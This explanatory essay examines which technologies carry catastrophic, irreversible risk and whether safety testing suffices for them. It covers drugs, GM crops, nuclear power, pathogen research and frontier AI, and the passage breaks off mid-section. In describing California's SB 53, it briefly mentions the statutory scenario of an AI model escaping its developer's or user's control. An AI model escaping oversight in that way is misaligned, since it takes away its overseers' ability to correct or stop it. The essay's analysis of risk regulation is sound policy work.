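# Which Technologies Carry Catastrophic Tail Risk, and Whether Safety Tests Are Enough for Them

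## Catastrophic tails, precaution and the practice of testing for safety

Governments let most new products onto the market once the products pass a set of tests, and rely on recalls, lawsuits and revised rules to deal with whatever the tests missed. These remedies may not work for a small class of technologies, because one missed defect could cause an irreparable loss. Scholars of risk, law and technology policy have argued since the 1970s about which technologies belong in this class and what to demand of them. Nuclear power was the early example. Much of the argument now concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

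In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company in the United States, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep infections. The company's control laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and cleared it, and the company shipped 633 crates around the country, mainly for children with sore throats. A month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory ran the first toxicity test and found diethylene glycol, a lethal compound used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the elixir. By the time they had retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, over 100 people were dead, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI that starts from this case.

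The other product is a hypothetical soil bacterium that a company engineers to supply wheat with nitrogen. It passes greenhouse and field-plot trials, and farmers spray it on a few thousand fields. Some years later, agronomists find that it crowds out microbes that other crops depend on. The company can stop selling it immediately, but by then the bacterium has multiplied and spread through dust and water to farms that never bought it.

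Both products passed their tests, but the tests missed a critical defect in each. Once such a defect gets through, the danger depends on how large the loss can grow and whether anyone can stop it.

### The vocabulary of extreme loss

*Tail risk* is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but far worse than the usual ones. For a homeowner, one such outcome is a fire that destroys the house.

A distribution of losses has a *fat tail* when extreme events are common enough to dominate the total or the average. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, explain this by comparing human weight with wealth. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding one person hardly changes the total weight of a large crowd, but one very rich person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Where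 losses behave like wealth, most of the harm comes from the largest single event, and a long run of quiet years is little guide to the average. Interdependence tends to produce such tails, because a shock in one place sets off others. Taleb and colleagues cite the financial crash of 2008, which followed decades of data so stable that economists had named the period "the great moderation".

*Ruin* is a loss from which a person, system or society cannot recover, as when a gambler loses all his money and can no longer bet. Small chances of ruin add up over repeated exposures. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p*, the chance of ruin over *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 63% after ten thousand exposures and over 99% after fifty thousand. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as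 if it were inevitable. That doesn't follow in general, because the calculation assumes that *p* stays roughly constant. If people learned enough to halve *p* after each exposure, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in ten thousand.

Ruin and fat tails are different, though easily confused. Hurricane losses have a fat tail, yet an insurer with enough reinsurance survives the worst year. A gambler who has ten coins and bets one at a time faces ruin even though his losses have no fat tail.

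*Maximal loss* is the largest loss a technology could credibly cause, whatever its probability. For the elixir, it was the death of everyone who might have drunk from 633 crates, an upper limit that someone could have worked out from the shipping records. For the bacterium, it is the loss of the affected harvests in every region where it can live.

All of this is easier to handle when probabilities are available. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist could supply a number for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein distinguishes Knightian uncertainty from bounded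 uncertainty, where people know only a range, say between 10% and 20%, and from ignorance, where they cannot even name the outcomes. He counts catastrophe from AI as a possible case of Knightian uncertainty, and notes that a technology can move from one condition to another as information comes in.

### What a testing norm takes for granted

A *testing-based safety norm* is a rule or practice that treats a product as safe enough once it has passed specified tests. Massengill followed a weak norm of its own in 1937. Under *approval regulation*, the state enforces such a norm. *Certified Safe* defines this as regulation in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The FDA approves drugs this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Whether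 a company or a government runs the tests, the practice relies on four assumptions.

1. *Failures show up in tests.* The elixir's defect did not, because no one checked for toxicity before selling it. That omission was easy to fix. Some defects are much harder to provoke on purpose, and others occur too rarely to appear in a trial of affordable length. For AI, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. An evaluator who gets a model to do something dangerous has learned that it can. An evaluator who tries and fails has learned less, since a better attempt might have succeeded.

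2. *Each failure stays bounded.* A bottle of elixir poisons the person who drinks it and leaves the neighbours alone. When harm is local in this way, a regulator who misjudges the odds pays a limited price for the mistake. A defect that spreads from one user to the next, or that strikes every user at once, removes the limit.

3. *Later use resembles the test.* The bacterium did well on a few plots and then met other soils, other climates and other crops. Scale alone can break the resemblance, because a dose that is harmless in small amounts may not be harmless in large ones. People can break it too, by finding uses that the tester never tried. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have managed such hazards, lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest risks to manage. A general-purpose AI model fits that description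 rather well.

4. *Errors can be corrected after release.* This requires somebody to notice the harm in time and then to have a remedy that works. In 1937 the doctors noticed within about a month, and inspectors could physically pick up the bottles. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off, whereas one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot call the copies back.

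These assumptions are not equally important. Tests often miss things, and customers use products in ways no tester imagined, but the practice survives because each failure is small and somebody can fix it. After the elixir killed over a hundred people, the United States passed a law in 1938 that made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This was trial and error with terrible consequences, but it worked because the people who made the mistake were still around to learn from it. With the bacterium, nobody could fix a failure that the tests missed, so the tests have to be right.

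*Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point about pollution. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later. That approach counts as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime.

People disagree about which real technologies resemble the invented bacterium. Taleb and colleagues say that genetically modified crops do, because they cross-breed with wild plants and nobody can separate the two again. They exempt nuclear power in small quantities because its harms stay local. The Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, dismisses their paper as the work of mathematicians who ignored "biological realities and constraints". The bacterium's spread is assumed in the example, but a claim that a real organism will spread needs evidence.

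### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proven harm. The rules differ so much that people who argue about "the" principle are often arguing about different things. Sunstein's 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* arranges them on a continuum from weak to strong.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, lack of proof is no reason to do nothing. The standard text is the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Almost nobody objects to this, but it doesn't settle much, because it removes one bad argument for inaction without requiring any particular action.

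The strong version of the precautionary principle requires the maker to prove safety. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, places the burden of proof on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". It also drops Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein notes that everything then depends on what the proponent has to show, and he cites four rules of increasing strictness from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest allows regulation despite uncertainty. The second keeps activities a margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology and the fourth prohibits the activity, in both cases unless the proponent can show that there is no appreciable risk.

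A precautionary principle can place a heavy burden of proof on makers while applying to few technologies. Taleb and colleagues require near-certainty of safety, which is about the strongest form of the principle, but only where the harm could be systemic and irreversible. Sunstein criticizes a principle that applies to every possible risk to health, safety or the environment. His main objection, that it forbids inaction as well as action, is weaker against the narrow version.

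Approval regulation already includes part of the strong precautionary principle, because the firm has to produce the evidence. It also assumes that tests can meet that burden, which is reasonable for most drugs. But a regulator could accept the strong principle for the bacterium and still have no idea which experiment would satisfy it.

### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator can approve something dangerous or refuse something safe. Massengill's control laboratory, acting as the company's own regulator, made the first error. The second is easy to overlook because it usually leaves no product to recall and no obvious victims.

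The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* warns that keeping a technology out of use may itself cause major long-term harm, and uses nuclear power as its example. Operators opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, but connected only 194 in the three decades after it. Given what is now known about climate change, the OECD asks whether avoiding nuclear power was precautionary or the opposite. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that respiratory illness due to coal-fired electricity caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010, compared with about 4,000 projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl in total.

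For a given quality of evidence, a stricter pass mark lets through fewer dangerous products but turns away more safe ones. Only better evidence reduces both errors. How strict the mark should be depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the product is dangerous, *L* the loss if the regulator approves a dangerous product, and *B* the benefit forgone if the regulator refuses a safe one. On expected value, approval makes sense when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the chance of danger has to be under 1%.

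Both inputs are hard to specify for a catastrophic technology. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody can assign a value to *p*, and people disagree about whether to treat ruin as a very large *L* or use a different rule. The errors also differ in whether they are reversible. A regulator who wrongly refuses the bacterium can approve it next year, with the loss of a year's harvests, but cannot undo a wrong approval. This favours refusing the bacterium, but refusal is also irreversible when the technology would have prevented some other irreversible harm, as the OECD suspects of nuclear power.

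### The dilemma of knowledge and control

Waiting for better information before deciding has a drawback, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". This passage is quoted more often than the rest of the book, an imbalance Genus and Stirling set out to correct in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

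Little is known about a technology's effects early on because many appear only once firms have scaled it up and people have rearranged their lives around it. By then it is hard to control because companies, workers and customers have a stake in keeping things as they are. Testing before release is an attempt to find some of these effects sooner, and a recall is an attempt to keep some control after release. The elixir was an easy case for both because a toxicity test would have found the poison and, after one month on sale, the product had no constituency to defend it.

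Regulation has worked better than the dilemma, taken literally, would imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that new technologies can carry familiar dangers. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known chemicals, whose effects regulators can predict. Complex systems such as reactors and airliners are harder to understand in advance, but they are controlled by relatively few competent organisations that can build in several layers of protection. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but the article counts it among the successes. The dilemma applies more strongly where the cause of harm is itself new, or where the outcome depends on how people respond to the technology.

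According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised societies to keep several technological options open and to prefer decisions whose errors can be detected quickly and corrected at little cost. Where the cost of correction is unknown, he favoured low fixed costs. He also preferred many small units to a few huge ones, even at some loss of efficiency. He was thinking of power stations and tower blocks. Small units don't protect against something that copies itself, so for the bacterium his advice amounts to caution before the first release.

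Anyone ruling on a particular technology should first screen it for the potential to cause an unrecoverable loss. Most products can injure people but don't pose that threat, and ordinary testing suits them well enough. If a technology does pose it, the next step is to estimate how likely the extreme outcome is, or to establish that no credible estimate exists. Only then can the decision-maker judge whether precaution is worth its drawbacks. The last two steps are to ask what tests could prove about this particular danger and to choose other requirements to cover what the tests can't. Drug approval, aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research offer decades of experience with those two steps, while frontier AI offers much less.

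## Criteria that separate a catastrophic technology from a merely dangerous one

Assessors screen a technology for catastrophic potential before they estimate any probabilities. They need to know how bad the outcome could get and whether anyone could stop it, and they can learn a good deal about both from physics, biology and market data. Seven questions recur in the literature, and there is evidence to help answer each one, though any of them can mislead.

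### Seven questions for the assessor

1. *How large is the maximal loss?* The best evidence is a physical limit, such as the quantity of poison shipped or the number of people living below a dam. Such a limit is only as good as the list of mechanisms behind it. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Scaling up from small accidents is risky too, because harm often grows faster than its cause. Taleb and colleagues point out that a fall from ten metres does more than ten times the damage of a fall from one.

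2. *Does the harm spread or replicate by itself?* For an organism, the evidence is how it reproduces, travels and survives outside the trial plot. For software, it is whether the program can copy itself and which machines it can reach. Taleb and colleagues argue that analysts can tell whether a harm is systemic from the connections alone, without knowing what form it will take. That is handy for a screen, but the connections only show where a harm could travel, and plenty of things spread widely without doing much damage. An isolated trial can mislead in the other direction. Oceans and mountains stop a forest fire but not something that travels by ship or plane.

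3. *Does the same failure reach many people at once?* Here the assessor needs market shares and, more importantly, a list of shared parts. Taleb and colleagues cite the nearly 90% of American corn that was genetically modified in 2014. That figure may overstate the common exposure, since it lumps together different modifications and a flaw in one need not affect the others. Counting brands can understate it. A thousand applications with different names may all run on one AI model.

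4. *Can the loss be reversed?* The most convincing evidence is a recall or repair that somebody has already carried out. The word itself causes trouble, though. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes two more useful meanings, the loss of flexibility for an uncertain future and the loss of something unique. An assessor also has to specify whose loss is at issue. A death is final for the person who dies, but the screen concerns the society, which may be able to carry on.

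5. *Does the harm outrun correction?* This means comparing two periods: how long the harm takes to pass the point of recovery, and how long people need to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. If the harm doubles every *d* days and the response takes *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the meantime. Something that doubles weekly grows about a thousandfold during a ten-week response. A drill can mislead because everyone taking part already knows that something has gone wrong. Bostrom imagines a climate in which greenhouse gases build up with little visible effect and temperatures then shoot up. People would begin to respond only after most of the damage was already on its way.

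6. *How many actors could cause it?* The evidence is cost, required skill and the scarcity of materials. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is part of the reason why only nine states have any. If a million people could cause a disaster and one in a hundred thousand would want to, the assessor should expect ten attempts. How much that matters depends on the damage per attempt. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one small nuclear device, civilisation probably survives, but if it is a pathogen that can kill billions, civilisation probably doesn't. Head counts of this kind go out of date as methods get cheaper.

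7. *Is there a record from which to learn?* Accidents and near misses, in the same technology or a similar one, show how things go wrong. The trouble is that a record contains only the failures that people survived. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup on a table, which merely wobbles in small or remote earthquakes. Its long survival is no evidence that it will withstand a large one nearby. A missing record proves little as well, since every new product starts without one.

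### How the published schemes draw the line

Taleb and colleagues contrast ordinary risk with ruin in a two-column table of twelve rows. Grouped by subject, and with near-repetitions merged, it looks like this:

| | Ordinary risk | Ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Localised and recoverable | Systemic and irreversible |
| Causes | Independent of each other | Interconnected |
| Statistics | Thin tails, probabilities that converge | Fat tails, probabilities that diverge |
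| Origin | Evolved, or built by tinkering from the bottom up | Human-made, engineered from the top down |
| Response | Cost-benefit analysis based on evidence | Precaution, avoidance at all costs |

The first two rows are usable criteria and match several of the seven questions. The third is harder to apply because the data needed to work out the shape of a tail don't exist for a new technology, so the assessor has to infer it from the connections. The origin row is the weakest. Taleb and colleagues argue that natural variations start small and die out locally if they are harmful, so that a long evolutionary history is evidence of safety. But they also discuss meteor strikes and diseases that jump from animals to people, which nobody engineered, and most bridges are top-down designs that threaten only the people on or under them. The last row is a conclusion about what to do, which someone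 could reject while accepting the rest of the table.

They also classify risks by whether the tails are fat or thin and whether the exposure is local or systemic. Precaution applies only to fat tails with systemic exposure. Fat tails with local exposure call for "rigorous risk management", and thin tails with systemic exposure call for calculated risks. They consider thin tails with local exposure safe.

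Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) separates two kinds of harm that this scheme combines, and proposes a principle for each. For irreversible harm, regulators who don't know its size or likelihood should spend money to keep the option of preventing it later. For catastrophic harm, they should take special precautions against the worst case. A harm can be of one kind without being of the other. Demolishing a medieval chapel is an irreversible but small loss, while a continent-wide harvest failure would be a catastrophe even though the crops grow again the following year. Irreversibility alone would therefore be a poor criterion, because it would include losses as small as the chapel. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) adds a reason to single out catastrophes, which is that politicians tend to delay when the costs of precaution fall now and the benefits lie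 far in the future.

Bostrom starts with the people who would cause the disaster. He describes four types of civilisational vulnerability and names most of them after imaginary histories.

- *Easy nukes (Type 1).* A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction make it extremely likely.
- *Safe first strike (Type 2a).* Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. If navies could easily track missile submarines, for instance, whichever side struck first in a nuclear war might escape retaliation.
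- *Worse global warming (Type 2b).* A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- *Surprising strangelets (Type 0).* A technology carries a hidden risk, and its users go ahead in the mistaken belief that the benefits are larger. The example is a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysts give this a negligible chance, although their analysis could contain an error, as the Castle Bravo calculation did.

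Pre-release tests look mainly for hidden defects, so they apply mostly to the strangelet case. A bomb that anyone can make at home works as intended, and inspecting a single exhaust pipe would not reveal global warming. Bostrom defines the other three types relative to the world as it is, with limited policing, weak global governance and people with widely varying motives. An assessor who looks only at the device will miss that a technology that would be ruinous under those conditions might be manageable under others.

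### Whether a mere possibility is enough

The philosopher Neil Manson offered a way to compare such schemes. He found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. A *damage condition* specifies the harm, a *knowledge condition* specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a *remedy* specifies what to do. Bostrom's hypothesis isn't a precautionary principle, but it fits this structure well enough for comparison.

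| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taleb and colleagues | Systemic, irreversible ruin | Suspected risk, no near-certainty of safety | Don't take the action |
| Sunstein, irreversible harm | Irreversible harm | Size and likelihood unknown | Buy an option to prevent it later |
| Sunstein, catastrophic harm | Catastrophe | Possible | Special precautions against the worst case |
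| Bostrom | Devastation of civilisation | Extremely likely by default | Stronger policing and global governance |

The schemes differ most in the knowledge column. For Taleb and colleagues, the "essential question" is whether global harm is possible at all. Bostrom sees a vulnerability only where devastation is the likely result of carrying on as usual. A technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation would therefore fall under Taleb's scheme but not Bostrom's.

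Manson objected to what he called the catastrophe principle, which applies whenever it is merely possible that an activity will cause catastrophic damage. His objection resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering, and critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run, so if mere possibility is enough, the principle can rule out both a technology and a ban on it.

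Requiring some evidence of harm before the precautionary principle applies leads to what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the standard of evidence is too high, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where its supporters wanted to use it. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that any plausible version of the principle needs a threshold for when a harm becomes a "real possibility". Even Taleb and colleagues need a threshold. They argue that certain natural risks have practically zero probability because the earth has survived trillions of variations a day for three billion years. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks and wants US agencies to estimate the probabilities and explain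 their reasoning.

The dispute is easier to settle for a screen, because a technology that fails it only gets a closer look, which weak evidence can justify even when it couldn't justify a ban. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. He had no evidence that this would happen, but he could name the mechanism, and that was enough for Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, to order calculations. They indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. Requiring a named mechanism, with no strong argument against any of its steps, seems about right at this stage. This condition excludes both the vengeful god and the idea that a new household appliance might somehow end the world.

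Studying a risk also has drawbacks. Bostrom imagines a case in which the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, resolving the question would have taken ten more years, and Nazi Germany might have been building its own bomb. In a case like that, Manson's objection becomes much stronger again.

### Catastrophe in numbers

Scholars who define catastrophe numerically set a very high threshold. Phillips-Robins reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He cites another scholar's suggestion that a disaster with ten thousand deaths would not qualify and one with ten million would. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) dies or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

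Legislators have set the threshold far lower. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

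New York's RAISE Act originally concerned "critical harm", meaning 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes an amendment that replaced this with California's definition, including its casualty threshold of 50. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

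Ten million deaths is 200,000 times California's figure. An AI incident that killed as many people as the 1937 elixir would be catastrophic under California's definition but fall far short of the scholars' thresholds. Neither side is necessarily mistaken, since California's definition triggers duties to publish and report, and an unnecessary report does much less harm than a missed warning. But it would be a mistake to read "catastrophic risk" in the statute and conclude that the model could cause a loss from which society can't recover. The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up over many small events, however large the total.

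High thresholds also have a weakness, because the number of deaths doesn't determine whether a society recovers. Phillips-Robins gives an estimated death toll of 22 million for Covid-19, which is above his threshold even though the pandemic, a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, didn't cause ruin.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Nobody can measure the maximal loss from an AI model before it exists, and measuring it afterwards is hard, so legislators have turned to the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to count. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Under the law's instructions for updating its definitions, in AGORA's copy, the test should be simple and verifiable by outsiders, and developers should be able to tell whether the law covers them, before training if possible.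 A count of operations meets these criteria fairly well, while a measure of dangerous capability does badly because somebody has to build the model before anyone can test what it can do.

The drawback is that the count measures effort rather than danger. It can include a harmless model because the developer spent heavily on it or trained it inefficiently. The more worrying error is to miss a dangerous model, which can happen when a better training method produces the same capability with fewer operations. The count also excludes any computing power that goes into running the finished model for users. The law covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data, so it misses a model trained only on, say, the biology of pathogens. The California legislature conceded part of this in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic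 risk in the future.

New York's original RAISE Act had a more elaborate test, requiring both 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes another clause that covered some cheaper models "with similar or equivalent capabilities" once their computing costs passed $5 million. That clause came closer to testing capabilities, which are what matter, but a developer would have had to judge equivalence before knowing whether the law applied. The final version follows California's test.

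These definitions are likely to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review them every year and align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question of which companies to cover among the design choices California faces, and describes the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

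Training compute bears on only the first of the seven questions, and only indirectly. It doesn't show whether a developer has published the model's weights, how many people use the model or how quickly anyone could shut it down. It is reasonable to use compute to decide which models to examine, but it is a poor substitute for examining them.

### A screening rule

A technology counts as catastrophic, rather than merely dangerous, if it meets two conditions. First, there is a credible mechanism by which its failure or use could cause a loss the exposed society could not recover from. Second, people cannot count on correcting the problem before the harm reaches that point. Both conditions are necessary, because people can survive and learn from a lesser disaster, and they can still use recall and repair when there is reliably time to correct the problem.

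Self-replication and shared exposure are routes to the first condition, but neither is necessary by itself, since a bomb doesn't replicate and a pathogen doesn't have to strike everyone on the same day. The assessor still has to name some route, or the claim of an enormous loss is unsupported. Nobody knows exactly how large a loss would prevent recovery, so the tens of millions of deaths in Phillips-Robins's definition work better as a signal to look closely than as a definition of ruin.

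A large number of capable actors and the lack of a track record aggravate a risk but don't make it catastrophic on their own. More actors make an attempt more likely, and a missing record makes the odds harder to estimate, but a million people who can each cause a small accident don't add up to a catastrophe. Easy nukes are the exception. When each attempt could destroy a city, the maximum loss is the combined loss from all the attempts people would plausibly make, and the assessor should apply the two conditions to that total.

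Cars and tobacco kill great numbers of people every year, but they don't qualify under this rule because the deaths happen separately. Taleb and colleagues note that no single day could practically account for 99% of a year's heart attacks, and the same goes for car crashes and lung cancers. Because the toll is spread out and recurring, people can count it, compare one year with the next and try seat belts or cigarette taxes. Taleb and colleagues also note that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but they think precaution in such cases has to be weighed against other considerations. Correction was slow and many smokers died in the meantime, so a high annual toll is a good reason for strict regulation, and possibly a more urgent one than a remote catastrophe, though it is a different problem from ruin. Cars could qualify if manufacturers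 sent the same faulty software update to every vehicle on one night, because a single failure would then affect all the drivers. An assessor would have to estimate again how large the loss could be.

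## The criteria applied to five technologies

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops since the 1990s and utilities have run nuclear power stations since the 1950s, so assessors can check claims about either against decades of experience. They have much less evidence about experiments that make pathogens more transmissible and about frontier AI, and the least about mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. The two conditions of the screening rule apply to all five.

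### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues describe two ways genetically modified crops could lead to ruin. The plants could spread into the wild and disrupt ecosystems, or a food that nearly everyone eats could turn out to be harmful. Corn worries them because so many processed foods contain its syrup, starch or meal. They don't specify the harm in either case, and they think they don't have to, because everyone's models may leave out the variables that matter.

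Taleb and colleagues base their case against genetically modified crops on how mistakes spread. They think selective breeding contains mistakes locally, as nature does. A genetic engineer can put a fish gene into a tomato, a combination that has never undergone natural selection, and seed companies can plant the result across a continent within a few years. By their account, the American food-safety review covers existing knowledge about the added protein, but not how the protein interacts with the rest of the plant or the extra pesticide that farmers spray on pesticide-resistant crops. They therefore want severe limits. To the objection that limits would worsen hunger, they reply that this is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and that the United States was turning more than 40% of its corn into ethanol anyway.

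Biologists answer that "genetically modified" is an arbitrary category for assessing risk, because the same method can silence one gene or make a plant produce its own insecticide. Breeders have also spent most of a century treating seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and have released thousands of the resulting varieties, usually without the review that regulators require for a single inserted gene. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were riskier than conventional ones, and recommended that regulators look at a plant's new traits rather than the method used to produce them. Genes also sometimes move between species in nature, but Taleb and colleagues answer that such transfers went through many generations of selection before they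 became common. That answer doesn't cover the irradiated varieties, which did not go through such selection.

The other reply is that there is no path from an escaped plant to global ruin. In 2003 a herbicide-resistant grass meant for golf courses escaped from field trials in Oregon, and it still grows along irrigation canals there. That supports the claim that nobody can take such a plant back. But the grass is a nuisance to farmers, not a catastrophe, and resistance to a herbicide gives a plant little advantage where nobody sprays that herbicide.

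The closest thing to a real test of the argument happened in 1970, before genetic engineering existed. About 85% of American corn then shared a trait that made it vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed roughly 15% of the national crop. Taleb and colleagues are therefore right to worry about planting the same thing everywhere. But the episode is poor evidence against genetic modification in particular, because breeders had introduced the trait by conventional means. The outbreak ended quickly because seed companies still had other corn to sell.

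Taleb and colleagues argue that years of harmless use don't show that modified crops are safe, just as a coffee cup's long survival doesn't show that it can't break. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from the record alone, but it applies equally to every new variety from conventional breeding, so it can't justify putting modified crops in a separate class. As a group, modified crops don't meet the first condition, because nobody has named a credible mechanism by which they would cause an unrecoverable loss. A particular organism still might meet it, and one designed to spread a trait through a whole wild population would deserve its own screening.

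### Nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues are much less worried about nuclear power, mainly because they regard its harm as local. They add that scientists have studied radiation extensively, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is possible. However, they would invoke the precautionary principle for nuclear power "in large quantities", without saying how many reactors that means, and they are uneasy about waste that stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years.

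The damage from Chernobyl is hard to call "local". In 1986 an explosion and fire at one reactor spread fallout over much of Europe, and Soviet authorities and their successors eventually moved about 350,000 people. British officials were still restricting the sale of sheep from some Welsh hills 25 years later. But the fallout thinned out as it travelled and decayed with time, whereas an infection can multiply as it spreads. Operators kept the plant's other reactors running, the last until 2000. The accident was a disaster for the region and left an exclusion zone that still exists, but it did not threaten the survival of the societies around it.

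In 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at Fukushima, and three reactor cores melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The United Nations committee that reviews radiation science has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute to radiation. Local authorities attribute over 2,000 deaths, mostly of old people, to the evacuation and its aftermath. Fukushima's toll strongly supports the milder rating.

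What might have happened supports it less. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people might have had to leave an area extending up to 250 kilometres from the plant, which includes Tokyo. Naoto Kan, then prime minister, later said this would have meant evacuating 50 million people. The largest possible loss from one badly placed plant is therefore considerably greater than any on record. The damage would still have been local on a world scale, but it's not obvious that Japan would have recovered.

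Few specialists claim that a reactor accident could ruin civilisation. They disagree mainly over how often serious accidents will happen and how many cancers low doses of radiation cause. Weapons are a better reason to judge nuclear power more harshly, because a country that can enrich uranium for its reactors is closer to being able to enrich it for bombs. How much civilian power adds to that danger depends on politics and inspection, so studies of reactor safety can't settle it. The reactors themselves are dangerous and need strict control, but they fall outside the catastrophic class on a global scale.

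### Research that makes pathogens more transmissible

Some virologists alter a virus so that it passes more easily between hosts, to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. A US advisory board first asked the teams to withhold details, but dropped its objection after they revised the papers. The US government paused funding for several kinds of such work from 2014 to 2017.

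The maximal loss has natural precedents. The 1918 influenza killed around 50 million people when the world's population was under two billion. H5N1 has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, although that figure excludes untested mild cases. A strain as lethal as that which spread as easily as ordinary flu could kill more than 15% of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

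It is uncertain whether one strain could both spread easily and kill a large share of the people it infects. Taleb and colleagues observe that evolution works against very lethal pathogens, because a host who dies quickly infects fewer people. In the Rotterdam experiment, the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air survived. But smallpox spread very well for centuries while killing about three in ten of the people it infected, so an assessor can't rely on the evolutionary argument to limit how lethal a contagious strain could be.

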